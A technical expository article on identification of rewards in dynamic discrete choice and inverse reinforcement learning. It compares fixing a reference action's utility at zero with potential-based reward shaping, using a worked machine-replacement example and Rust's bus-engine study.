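# Setting a reference action's utility to zero and potential-based reward shaping: whether they describe the same freedom in inferred rewards

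## The shared model and the question

Inverse reinforcement learning, a term from machine learning, means inferring from a record of someone's choices the rewards they were pursuing. Econometricians had already been doing much the same thing for years under the name of dynamic discrete choice estimation. Their models describe an agent who looks ahead and chooses repeatedly among a few actions.

A classic example from economics is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which draws on ten years of monthly records on 104 buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used the dates on which the maintenance superintendent, Harold Zurcher, replaced engines to infer the costs Zurcher had in mind. Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual engineering problem, which is to compute the best replacement schedule from known costs.

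In both econometrics and machine learning, many different rewards lead to exactly the same choices. Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action, the reference action, at zero in every state. Machine-learning researchers prefer to describe the whole set of rewards that fit the choices, chiefly through potential shaping, which uses a function of the state to change the reward without changing behaviour. The relation between the two approaches is exact, but stating it requires some formal setup.

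### Choosing with an eye to the future

The common framework is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, an immediate reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition matrix P_a for each action, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In a very small example, an owner has a machine that is either new or old, and each period the owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping the machine makes it old next period, whatever it was before, and replacing it makes it new. Keeping yields a reward of 1 when the machine is new and 0 when it is old. Replacing yields −2 when it is new and −4 when it is old, because the trade-in value falls with age.

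Later rewards count for less. The discount factor β, a number below one, is the weight on a reward that arrives one period later (machine-learning papers often write γ). For the machine β = 0.9, so a unit of reward next period is worth 0.9 today and a unit the period after is worth 0.81. The agent wants the largest expected discounted sum of rewards, and the value function V(s) is the most it can expect starting from state s. Nobody has to enumerate whole futures to find V, because it satisfies the Bellman equation:

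V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + β E[V(s') | s,a] }

The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the reward now plus the discounted value next period. The quantity in braces, written Q(s,a), is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing optimally afterward.

With these rewards, the owner does best by never replacing the machine. Keeping it for ever gives V(new) = 1 and V(old) = 0. Replacing a new machine would give −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1, and replacing an old one would give −4 + 0.9 × 1 = −3.1, both worse than keeping.

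In the inverse problem, the analyst observes the states and actions and can estimate the transition matrices from them, but does not know the reward r.

### Shocks the analyst cannot see

A model like this predicts the same action whenever the state is the same, but in real records the action varies. In the simplest version of Rust's bus model, Zurcher would have replaced every engine at the same threshold mileage. He actually replaced them at mileages ranging from about 82,000 to 387,000.

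The simplest fix is to add an error term to the predicted choice. Rust rejected this as inconsistent because it assumes that an agent optimises but also deviates from the optimum at random. He instead attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. Zurcher knew things about each bus beyond its mileage, and he chose optimally given what he knew.

Each period brings a shock ε(a) for every action. The agent sees the shocks before choosing and gains r(s,a) + ε(a). Rust also needed an assumption he called conditional independence, under which the shocks depend on the past only through the state that the analyst observes and, given that state and the action, do not affect the next state. He conceded that this assumption is strong, but it means that expectations about the future do not depend on today's shocks. The agent therefore takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where Q(s,a)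 = r(s,a) + β E[V(s') | s,a] and V(s) now means the expected value of a state before its shocks arrive.

Deriving formulas requires a distribution, usually the type 1 extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, with independent draws across actions and periods. At unit scale, a draw falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−m))), where m is a location parameter. The mean is m + 0.577, so setting m = −0.577 makes it zero.

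The attraction of this distribution lies in how it handles a maximum. Each total Q(s,a) + ε(a) is itself Gumbel, with location ν(a) = Q(s,a) − 0.577. The probability that all the totals fall below x is the product of the separate probabilities, and the product collapses to exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^ν(a) over the actions. That is one more Gumbel distribution, with location log S. Its mean is log S + 0.577, and the two constants cancel, which leaves

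V(s) = log Σ_a exp( r(s,a) + β E[V(s') | s,a] )

This is the soft Bellman equation, in which the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. This logarithm always exceeds the maximum, but by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

The choice probabilities come out of the same product. Multiply the density of action a's total at x by the probability that every other total lies below x, and the result is e^ν(a) e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)). Integrating over x gives e^ν(a)/S, or

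π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Machine-learning researchers call this rule softmax and the function π a stochastic policy. Econometricians call the rule the multinomial logit and the values of π conditional choice probabilities. The soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution V for each reward. If two guesses at V differ by at most some amount, substituting them into the right-hand side of the equation gives results that differ by at most β times that amount, so repeated substitution converges to a single V.

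### The machine with shocks

Suppose the owner of the machine faces unit-scale, mean-zero shocks of this kind. Write d for V(new) − V(old). Keeping leads to an old machine and replacing to a new one from either state, so the future counts against keeping by the same amount, 0.9d, whether the machine is new or old. The log-odds of keeping are therefore 3 − 0.9d for a new machine and 4 − 0.9d for an old one. Subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other gives a single equation in d:

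d = 1 + log(1 + e^(−(3 − 0.9d))) − log(1 + e^(−(4 − 0.9d)))

The solution is d ≈ 1.076, which puts the log-odds at about 2.032 and 3.032.

| State | Reward for keeping | Reward for replacing | V(s) | Probability of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | −2 | 1.547 | 0.884 |
| Old | 0 | −4 | 0.471 | 0.954 |

The owner is less likely to replace an old machine than a new one. That would be strange for buses, but it follows here because age lowers the reward for keeping by 1 and the reward for replacing by 2. In the long run, the owner replaces the machine in about one period in twenty, but would never replace it without shocks.

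### The same equations from entropy

Machine-learning researchers arrived at these formulas in a different way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) starts from the fact that writing a reward by hand is hard, even for a robot that must put a peg in a hole using camera images. People can often demonstrate a task more easily than they can specify its reward, so it makes sense to infer the reward from demonstrations.

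Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart introduced, starts with features, which are measurable quantities that the reward might depend on, such as distance driven or fuel burnt. It looks for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the demonstrator's. Many policies match these totals, so the method selects the one with the greatest causal entropy, whose actions are most random given what the agent knows at each step. The entropy of a distribution q over actions is H(q) = −Σ_a q(a) log q(a), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Solving this constrained problem gives one Lagrange multiplier per feature, and the multipliers act as the feature weights in a reward function.

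The resulting policy maximises the discounted sum of r(s,a) + H(π(·|s)), which is ordinary reward plus a bonus for randomising. In a single state, the agent picks probabilities q to maximise Σ_a q(a)Q(s,a) + H(q). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0. Hence q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is softmax again. For every action, Q(s,a) − log q(a) then equals log Σ_b exp Q(s,b), so this is also the maximum value of the objective. Substituting it into the Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation.

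*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states that the model with shocks and the model with an entropy bonus match exactly if the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and the bonus has weight one. The same reward and discount factor then produce the same Q, policy and distribution of observable data in both models. A nonzero shock mean would shift all the values by a constant without changing the choices.

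The estimation methods nearly coincide too. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation afresh for each trial reward and searches for the reward that makes the observed choices most likely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that this algorithm follows the same gradient as maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is a weighted sum of features. With discounting, the estimators differ even though the model is the same. The entropy method then corresponds to a likelihood that gives later choices less weight, as Gleave and Toyer work out, while econometricians ordinarily weight all choices equally.

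*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains why a bonus for randomness is equivalent to hidden shocks. An agent tends to choose an action when its shock is favourable, so the shocks the agent collects are better than average. The expected shock for a chosen action a is −log π(a|s), and the average of this over the actions, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy of the policy. For a new machine, the expected shock is 2.15 when the owner replaces it and 0.12 when the owner keeps it. Weighted by how often each happens, these average about 0.36 units of reward per decision.

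In the econometric reading, those 0.36 units are real gains from circumstances that nobody recorded. In the literal entropy reading, the owner enjoys being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and Gleave and Toyer offer a milder version in which the entropy term models random mistakes. These accounts all imply the same records of states and actions, so we cannot use such records to tell them apart. An economist adding up the owner's welfare would still have to decide whether to include the 0.36.

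### What the reward is for

An analyst needs the reward to predict the owner's choices only if something changes. If nothing changed, the tabulated choice probabilities would be enough to predict that the owner would go on keeping 88.4% of new machines.

Economists mostly want to predict the effects of a policy and determine who gains from it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily at a nearly constant rate, so past data show almost nothing about what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the market would settle under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

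In machine learning, the reward is usually used to train an agent, often for situations that the demonstrations did not cover. A carmaker might hope, for example, that a reward inferred from city driving will produce sensible driving on country roads. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

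Both uses involve a counterfactual, which is a prediction of behaviour or welfare after a stated change in the rewards, the available actions or the transitions. For the machine, the change might be a subsidy for replacement, a ban on replacement, or a sturdier version that sometimes stays new for a second period.

### What behaviour leaves open

Choice probabilities carry less information than a reward function. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), so the data determine how much better one action is than another in a given state, but not the level of Q there. The machine has four rewards but only two free probabilities, one in each state. In general, the data leave one number per state undetermined.

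A second reward function for the machine shows how much the candidates can differ. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of that action's probability, which gives −0.12 for keeping a new machine, −2.15 for replacing it, −0.05 for keeping an old machine and −3.08 for replacing it. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one in each state, so V is zero everywhere, future value has no effect on the choice, and softmax returns the original probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) uses this construction as a convenient stand-in for the true reward. An owner with these rewards would act exactly like the original owner in every period, but would gain less from keeping a new machine than from keeping an old one, whereas the original owner gains more.

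All the rewards that produce the same behaviour in a given environment form an equivalence class. A quantity is identified if it has the same value for every reward that fits the data. For example, the probability of keeping a new machine is identified even though the reward for keeping it is not. A normalization is a rule that picks one reward from each equivalence class, and setting the reference action's reward to zero is the best-known example.

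These definitions assume that the analyst knows the transition matrices and that the agent knows them too. They also treat the discount factor as known, since recovering it from choices needs further assumptions. Multiplying rewards and shocks by the same number changes no choice, so van der Laan and colleagues, like most people in both fields, fix the scale of the shocks at one and measure rewards against it. Doubling the rewards then changes behaviour, so the remaining freedom in the rewards does not include their scale.

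Specialists in this model describe the zero-reward rule differently. Kang calls it a normalization rather than a restriction, because it rules out no pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that the reference reward is known "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can fit the data perfectly and still give wrong predictions once the environment changes. Both statements are true, but they concern different uses of the reward.

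Potential shaping allows one arbitrary number per state, and a reference action's reward is also one number per state. This suggests that the two freedoms may be the same, but two sets of reward changes can have the same dimension and still contain different changes. Is the freedom that econometricians remove by fixing a reference action's reward the same freedom that potential shaping describes? And what does an analyst assume about the owner when using one reward from the class to predict what the owner will do in changed circumstances?

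## Fixing the reward of one action at zero

With A actions and X states, there are AX rewards but only (A − 1)X free choice probabilities, so the analyst needs X more restrictions, however much data there is. John Rust showed in a 1994 handbook chapter that dynamic discrete choice models have this problem in general. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined exactly what an analyst must assume to identify the rewards.

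### What has to be held fixed

Magnac and Thesmar consider an agent whose choices the analyst observes in two periods. The assumptions are those of the previous section, except that the shocks need not be Gumbel. The theorem then holds four things fixed:

- the discount factor
- the distribution of the shocks
- the reward of the reference action in every first-period state
- the value of taking the reference action in every second-period state

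Given these four, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the choice probabilities. The theorem also says that if the analyst changes any of the four, some other set of rewards fits the same data just as well, so the analyst can never tell from the fit that one of them was wrong.

The bus-engine records illustrate this for the discount factor. Rust first assumed that operating costs rise linearly with mileage. Under that assumption, a discount factor of 0.9999 fitted the newer buses somewhat better than a factor of zero, with log-likelihoods of −132.4 and −134.7. When he let operating costs take any value at each mileage, both discount factors gave −110.832. A manager who hardly discounts the future and one who ignores it can replace engines in the same pattern if their costs differ in the right way.

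The fourth item on the list comes from the two-period set-up, where everything after the first period enters through the second-period values. If the horizon is infinite and rewards do not change over time, the reference rewards determine those values, so the analyst need only fix r(s,J) in every state. With a finite horizon, Magnac and Thesmar need an assumption about the reference action in every period, so knowing its value at the final date is not enough. Assuming that the reference action is absorbing, like a retirement from which nobody returns, does not help either, because this testable claim about behaviour does not determine how much the agent gains from being retired.

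### From one known reward to all the others

With an infinite horizon and the Gumbel shocks of the previous section, the analyst can recover the rewards in three steps set out by Kang. The reference action J is keeping the machine, and the analyst sets its reward to zero in both states.

The first step is the Hotz–Miller inversion, named after V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who published it in 1993. Given a distribution for the shocks, the choice probabilities in a state determine all the differences between action values in that state. For Gumbel shocks, these differences are the log-odds of the choices, so replacing the machine is worth 2.032 less than keeping it when it is new and 3.032 less when it is old. Other distributions give other formulas, which often have to be solved numerically, but the inversion still works.

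The second step finds the value function. The softmax rule implies that log π(J|s) = Q(s,J) − V(s), so the value of a state exceeds the value of the reference action by −log π(J|s). Writing out Q(s,J) gives

V(s) = r(s,J) − log π(J|s) + β E[V(s') | s,J]

The analyst knows everything here except V. The logarithm of a sum is gone, leaving X linear equations in X unknowns. They describe an agent who always takes action J and collects r(s,J) − log π(J|s) each period. The second term compensates for the real agent taking J only when J is best. As with the soft Bellman equation, substitution brings any two guesses at V closer together, so the equation is a contraction and has exactly one solution.

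Keeping the machine always leads to an old machine, so the equation for an old machine, V(old) = 0.047 + 0.9 V(old), involves only V(old). Solving it gives V(old) = 0.471. Then V(new) = 0.123 + 0.9 × 0.471 = 0.547.

In the third step, the differences from the first step give the remaining action values, and subtracting the discounted future leaves the rewards:

r(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) − β E[V(s') | s,a]

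The inferred reward for replacing a new machine is 0.547 − 2.155 − 0.493 = −2.1, and for replacing an old one it is 0.471 − 3.079 − 0.493 = −3.1, up to rounding. The owner's actual rewards were −2 and −4, respectively.

These steps work for any known reward, not just zero, and the reference action can differ between states. Rawat and Rust's condition is that the analyst knows the reward of one action in each state, which supplies exactly the X missing restrictions.

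### The same result in one equation

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, put the whole recovery into a single matrix equation. Stack the rewards of action a over the states into a vector r_a, do the same for V, and write ψ_a for the vector of −log π(a|s). The value of a state exceeds the value of any action by that action's ψ, so for every action

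V = r_a + βP_a V + ψ_a, and therefore r_a = (I − βP_a)V − ψ_a

where I is the identity matrix. Applied to the reference action, the same equation gives V:

V = (I − βP_J)^(-1) (r_J + ψ_J)

The inverse exists because it is the sum I + βP_J + β²P_J² + …, which converges when β is below one. Substituting this V into the equation for r_a gives

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a

with A_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP_J)^(-1) and b_a = A_a ψ_J − ψ_a. (The matrix A_a always carries a subscript; A alone is the number of actions.) The analyst can compute A_a from the transitions and the discount factor, and b_a from those and the choice probabilities. The only unknown on the right is r_J. If r_J is zero, then r_a = b_a, so b_a is what an econometrician reports as the reward of action a after setting the reference reward to zero.

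For replacing the machine, the rows of A_a are (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.9, 1.9), and b_a is (−2.1, −3.1). With the owner's actual rewards for keeping, 1 and 0, the formula gives the correct rewards for replacing, which are 0.1 − 2.1 = −2 for a new machine and −0.9 − 3.1 = −4 for an old one. The rows of A_a always sum to one, because multiplying a vector of ones by I − βP gives 1 − β in every entry for any transition matrix P. Adding a constant to the reference reward in every state therefore adds the same constant to every other reward.

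The product (I − βP_J)^(-1) r_J is the reference value V^J, the discounted reward from taking the reference action forever. So A_a r_J equals V^J − βP_a V^J, which closely resembles potential shaping. For the machine, V^J is 1 and 0, the values of never replacing it in the model without shocks. Setting the reward for keeping to zero changes the reward for replacing a new machine from −2 to −2 − 1 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.1. The 1 is what the owner would have gained by keeping the machine now, and the 0.9 is the discounted gain from having a new machine to keep next period.

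So −2.1 is the value of a comparison between two plans, not really the reward for replacing a machine. A corollary in Magnac and Thesmar shows that, once the discount factor and the shock distribution are fixed, the data identify one such comparison without any assumption about the reference action. It compares taking action a now and J next period with taking J in both periods, where the agent chooses optimally after that. For the machine, replacing and then keeping leaves an old machine after two periods, and so does keeping twice. The values after that cancel, and the comparison is exactly −2.1 for a new machine and −3.1 for an old one, whichever reward in the equivalence class the owner has. With other transitions, the later values may not cancel, and b_a would then differ from this comparison.

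### A habit from static choice models

Setting one alternative's reward to zero is harmless in a static model, where today's choice does not affect the future. Someone choosing between a bus and a car compares their rewards, and adding the same number to both does not change the choice. The analyst can therefore set the bus's reward to zero and measure the car's reward relative to it.

If β is zero, or if every action has the same transition matrix, then A_a is the identity and the matrix equation reduces to r_a − r_J = log π_a − log π_J. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that this is ordinary logistic regression. The data then determine the difference between any two rewards in the same state, and setting one action's reward to zero only chooses the point from which to measure them. Rust built the bus model as an extension of Daniel McFadden's static model, which is the special case where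 actions do not affect the next state. The extension keeps the logit formula but replaces r with Q, so it is easy to see how the convention of setting one reward to zero was kept too.

In a dynamic model, however, the data do not determine differences between rewards. The actual rewards for keeping and replacing a new machine differ by 3, but the normalized rewards differ by 2.1. An analyst who followed the practice for static models would subtract the reward for keeping from the rewards for both actions in each state. This leaves a reward of 0 for keeping, −3 for replacing a new machine and −4 for replacing an old one. These rewards do not reproduce the owner's behaviour. The probability of replacing a new machine falls from 11.6% to 4.9%, and that of replacing an old one from 4.6% to 1.8%, because the subtraction removes the advantage of owning a new machine, which was part of the reason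 for buying one.

### Other restrictions that do the same job

Instead of fixing the reward of one action, an analyst can get the X restrictions from other assumptions, for example that some reward does not depend on some state variable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to fixing the rewards of action J at a particular vector. The equations r_a = A_a r_J + b_a place (A − 1)X linear restrictions on AX rewards. Adding X more that are independent of these and of one another leaves a single solution, which includes a vector of rewards for action J. If the analyst had fixed action J's rewards at that vector from the start, the equations would have given the same rewards for every other action.

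The equivalence is limited because the vector that the other restrictions produce depends on the choice probabilities, so the analyst usually cannot specify it in advance. A rule such as "this cost is the same in every state" would produce different vectors for different owners.

The restrictions must also be independent. Suppose an analyst of the machine assumes that neither reward depends on age. This gives two restrictions, the right number, but the matrix equation implies that the reward for replacing falls with age by 1 more than the reward for keeping does, so at least one of the rewards must depend on age. The assumption is inconsistent with the data, and even if it were consistent, it would not determine the overall level of the rewards.

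Economists who study when firms enter and leave a market typically set a scrap value, an entry cost or a fixed cost to zero. In a simple model, a firm is either in the market or out of it and chooses each period whether to be active. The analyst has already estimated the firm's profit before fixed costs from other data. A firm that stays out gets nothing, by assumption, and one that leaves gets the scrap value of its plant. A firm that stays in gets its profit less a fixed cost, and one that enters also pays an entry cost. The analyst therefore has to infer three unknown amounts from only two choice probabilities.

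Setting the scrap value to zero gives inactivity a reward of zero in both states. This is the usual form of the zero-reward rule, with the outside option as the reference action. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead specifies the reward for staying in the market. The choice affects the other estimates. In Kalouptsidi and colleagues' numerical example, zero fixed costs make being in the market look very profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be high to explain why some firms stay out or leave. With a zero scrap value, entering looks less attractive, so the estimated entry cost has to be low or even negative to explain why any firms enter.

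Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that analysts rarely have data that would justify either zero. Shipping is an exception, because prices are recorded for ships both when new and at demolition, and their scrap value varies a great deal with market conditions. In a model of American farmland, Paul Scott set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero, also because he lacked guidance about their size. The practice has spread to machine learning. For example, Rawat and Rust cite a recent model of readers of serialised fiction that gives stopping a reward of zero.

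### What the bus-engine study restricted

In Rust's model, keeping an engine with mileage x yields −c(x), where c is the monthly operating cost. Replacing it yields −RC − c(0), where RC is the price of a new engine less the scrap value of the old one. RC does not vary with mileage. Rust sets c(0) to zero because adding a constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. He also fixes the mean and variance of the shocks.

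Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals, which gives 180 rewards but only 90 independent choice probabilities. Holding the replacement cost constant gives 89 restrictions, and setting c(0) = 0 gives one more. If operating costs are otherwise unrestricted, these 90 restrictions are exactly enough to identify the rewards. Rust also described operating costs by curves with only a few parameters. This added restrictions that the data could have rejected, but his tests rejected none of the curves.

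The assumption to worry about is that the replacement cost is constant. Kalouptsidi and colleagues observe that the cost of replacing an engine could well depend on its mileage, for instance because a worn engine fetches less. The small machine was designed to have this feature: its trade-in value falls with age, so an old one costs more to replace. Suppose an analyst nevertheless assumes that replacing yields the same reward at both ages and that keeping a new machine yields zero. Let k be the unknown reward for keeping an old one. The matrix equation gives 0.9k − 2.1 for replacing a new machine and 1.9k − 3.1 for replacing an old one. These are equal only if k = 1, which makes both −1.2.

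| Restriction | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the owner's actual rewards) | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Keeping yields zero | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | −3.1 |
| Replacing yields zero | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrictions of the bus-engine study | 0 | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

All four rows produce the same choice probabilities. In the last two, keeping an old machine is better than keeping a new one, when in truth it is worse. The owner is reluctant to replace an old machine because its trade-in value is low. These restrictions don't allow for that, so the reluctance appears in the estimates as pleasure from running an old machine.

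Kang describes replacement as the anchor action of the bus-engine study and says its payoff was specified rather than estimated. The original paper contradicts this. Rust estimated the replacement cost, RC, along with the operating costs and obtained 11.7 for the newer buses and 10.1 for the 1975 ones, on the scale of the shocks. He then used accounting data on actual replacement costs, $9,499 for the newer buses, to convert the estimates into dollars.

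The description is still close to the truth in one respect, because estimating a constant replacement cost with c(0) = 0 selects the same rewards, apart from an overall constant, as setting the reward for replacement to zero. If we add RC to every reward in the bus model, replacing yields zero at every mileage, keeping yields RC − c(x), and no choice changes. The last two rows of the table differ in the same way, by 1.2 in every entry. Both approaches assume that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage. Zurcher's replacement dates alone could not have tested this assumption, because unrestricted operating costs can fit any pattern in the dates.

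## Potential shaping and the rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The four rewards in the last table are only a few of the rewards that explain the owner's choices. Potential shaping describes them all, although it was invented to help an artificial agent learn faster when the reward was already known.

### Help for a slow learner

A reinforcement-learning agent finds a good policy by trial and error. If the only reward is for reaching a distant goal, the agent may wander for a long time before receiving it. Designers therefore add small rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, after a method of training animals.

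Added rewards can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball and learns to touch it over and over without ever trying to score.

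In both cases, the agent could go round a loop and collect the bonus again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of addition that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes a reward R(s,a,s'), which may depend on the next state s', to

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + βΦ(s') − Φ(s)

An agent that moves to a state of higher potential gains, but it has to give the gain back when it returns. To see what happens with discounting, add up the extra terms over the first T periods:

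Σ β^t (βΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = β^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1

The sum telescopes because every potential except the first and last appears twice, with opposite signs. With finitely many states and β below one, the term β^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the total reward from the starting state s_0 by −Φ(s_0), whatever the agent does. Since every policy's total changes by the same amount, the best policy stays best and the gaps between policies stay the same. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

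The name comes from physics, where the energy needed to move against a force like gravity depends only on where the path starts and ends. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Evan Porteus established a similar result in 1975, before the name was in use.

Shaping lowers both V(s) and Q(s,a) by Φ(s). If the designer could set Φ equal to the optimal value function, every state in the shaped problem would have a value of zero, and the agent could choose well from the immediate reward alone. In practice the designer has to guess this function. For an agent crossing a grid on which 80% of moves succeed, Ng and colleagues based the potential on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the number of steps left. Parr adds an observation by Eric Wiewiora that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ instead of zero.

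A designer can use this freedom to speed up learning without changing what the agent eventually does. The same freedom is a problem for an analyst trying to infer the reward, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

### Why no other addition is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Let F(s,a,s') be any fixed term that a designer might add to a reward.

- If F has the form βΦ(s') − Φ(s), then R and R + F have the same optimal policies for every transition law and every reward R.
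- If F does not have this form, there are some transition law and some reward R for which adding F changes the optimal policies.

Doubling a reward R also preserves the optimal policies in every environment. This is not a counterexample, because doubling R means adding R to it, and adding R to a different reward could change that reward's optimal policies.

A proof of the converse can start from a reward of zero, which makes every policy optimal. If F is always safe, every policy must remain optimal when F is the whole reward. This must hold under any transition law, so the rest of the proof consists of choosing convenient ones.

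First, F cannot depend on the action. If F(s,a,s') were larger than F(s,b,s'), we could choose a transition law under which a and b both lead from s to s' with certainty, and b would then be the worse choice. So we can write F as F(s,s').

Next, pick any state z as a home state, and consider laws under which an agent at home stays there. Staying is worth W = F(z,z)/(1 − β). An agent that goes straight home from s gets v(s) = F(s,z) + βW. Now choose a law under which one action leads from s to home, while another leads to s', from which every action leads home. The direct route and the detour must be equally good, which means that

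F(s,s') + βv(s') = v(s)

Hence F(s,s') = v(s) − βv(s'), which is a shaping term with Φ = −v. The argument also works, with small changes, when s, s' and z are not all different.

These laws let the agent jump between any two states, but a designer often knows that such jumps are impossible. For example, a robot on a grid can move only to a neighbouring square, even if the designer doesn't yet know where the walls are. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves the converse for a much smaller set of laws. It rules out transitions the designer knows to be impossible and requires only that, where two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them.

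### Every transition law, or this one

The theorem has two universal quantifiers, over transition laws and over rewards, and it helps to see what each contributes. Suppose the transition law is fixed but F must still be safe for every reward. Starting from a reward of zero again, every policy must be optimal under F alone. Let v(s) be the value they all share. Every action a must then satisfy

E[F(s,a,s') | s,a] + βE[v(s') | s,a] = v(s)

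The average of F over next states therefore equals the average of a shaping term, with Φ = −v as before. But under a single law, F can be larger than the shaping term for some next states and smaller for others, as long as the average stays the same. This is ruled out only if F must also be safe under other laws.

The actions must be exactly equal under F because F has to preserve the optimal policy for every reward. For a single reward, F could favour some actions over others without changing the optimal policy, as long as the best action remained the best.

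The 1999 theorem quantifies over transition laws and rewards, but an analyst who watches one agent is dealing with only one of each. The theorem therefore does not show that shaping covers everything the analyst cannot determine. To establish what the analyst cannot determine, we need a theorem about a single environment.

### One environment and softmax choices

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, supply one for agents that choose by the softmax rule. Fix the transition matrices and the discount factor, and consider rewards r(s,a) that depend only on the state and action. Two such rewards, r and r', lead to the same choice probabilities if and only if some function Φ satisfies

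r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[Φ(s') | s,a] − Φ(s)

For the "if" direction, let Q and V be the soft value functions for r. We can check that Q − Φ and V − Φ solve the soft Bellman equation for r':

r'(s,a) + βE[V(s') − Φ(s') | s,a] = r(s,a) + βE[V(s') | s,a] − Φ(s) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s also subtracts it from the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, so the state's value becomes V(s) − Φ(s), as required. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so these are the value functions for r'. Within each state, all the action values shift by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

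For the "only if" direction, suppose r and r' produce the same probabilities π, and let V and V' be their value functions. The formula that recovered the rewards in the previous section, r(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) − βE[V(s') | s,a], also holds with r' and V'. The terms in log π are equal, so subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = βE[V(s') − V'(s') | s,a] − (V(s) − V'(s))

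This is potential shaping with Φ = V − V'. The potential that separates two rewards is the difference between their value functions.

Cao and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the value function. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed choice probabilities and has v as its value function. The same formula gives this reward, with v in place of V. Setting v to zero makes the reward equal the logarithm of the choice probability. For the machine, this corresponds to Φ(new) = 1.547 and Φ(old) = 0.471, which are the owner's original values.

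Writing x for Φ(new) and y for Φ(old), we can list every reward that explains the owner's choices:

| State | Reward for keeping | Reward for replacing |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1 − x + 0.9y | −2 − 0.1x |
| Old | −0.1y | −4 + 0.9x − y |

Setting x = −8 and y = −10, for example, gives the rewards under the restrictions of the bus-engine study.

Both Kang and Cao and colleagues note that Magnac and Thesmar had already obtained essentially this result for dynamic discrete choice models.

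Ng and colleagues' term βΦ(s') − Φ(s) is the same in every environment, but the formula averages it over next states and so depends on the transition law. For example, the entry for replacing a new machine contains 0.9x − x only because replacing leads to a new machine. Two rewards r(s,a) that are equivalent under one transition law may therefore lead to different choices under another.

Cao and colleagues also remark, in apparent contradiction of their own theorem, that shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards behind a given policy when the transition law is fixed. The remark is correct for agents that always take the best action, the case Ng and colleagues considered, and for rewards that depend on the next state. For softmax choices and rewards r(s,a), the proof above shows that averaged shaping terms do describe all the rewards behind a policy.

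### Rewards that depend on the next state

Machine-learning papers often let the reward depend on the next state, as in R(s,a,s'). Only the average of this reward over the possible next states affects an agent's choices. Suppose a dealer delivered an old machine by mistake in one replacement out of ten. A reward of −2 for every replacement has the same average as a reward of −3 when the delivered machine is new and +7 when it is old, so the owner's choices could not show which reward is the right one.

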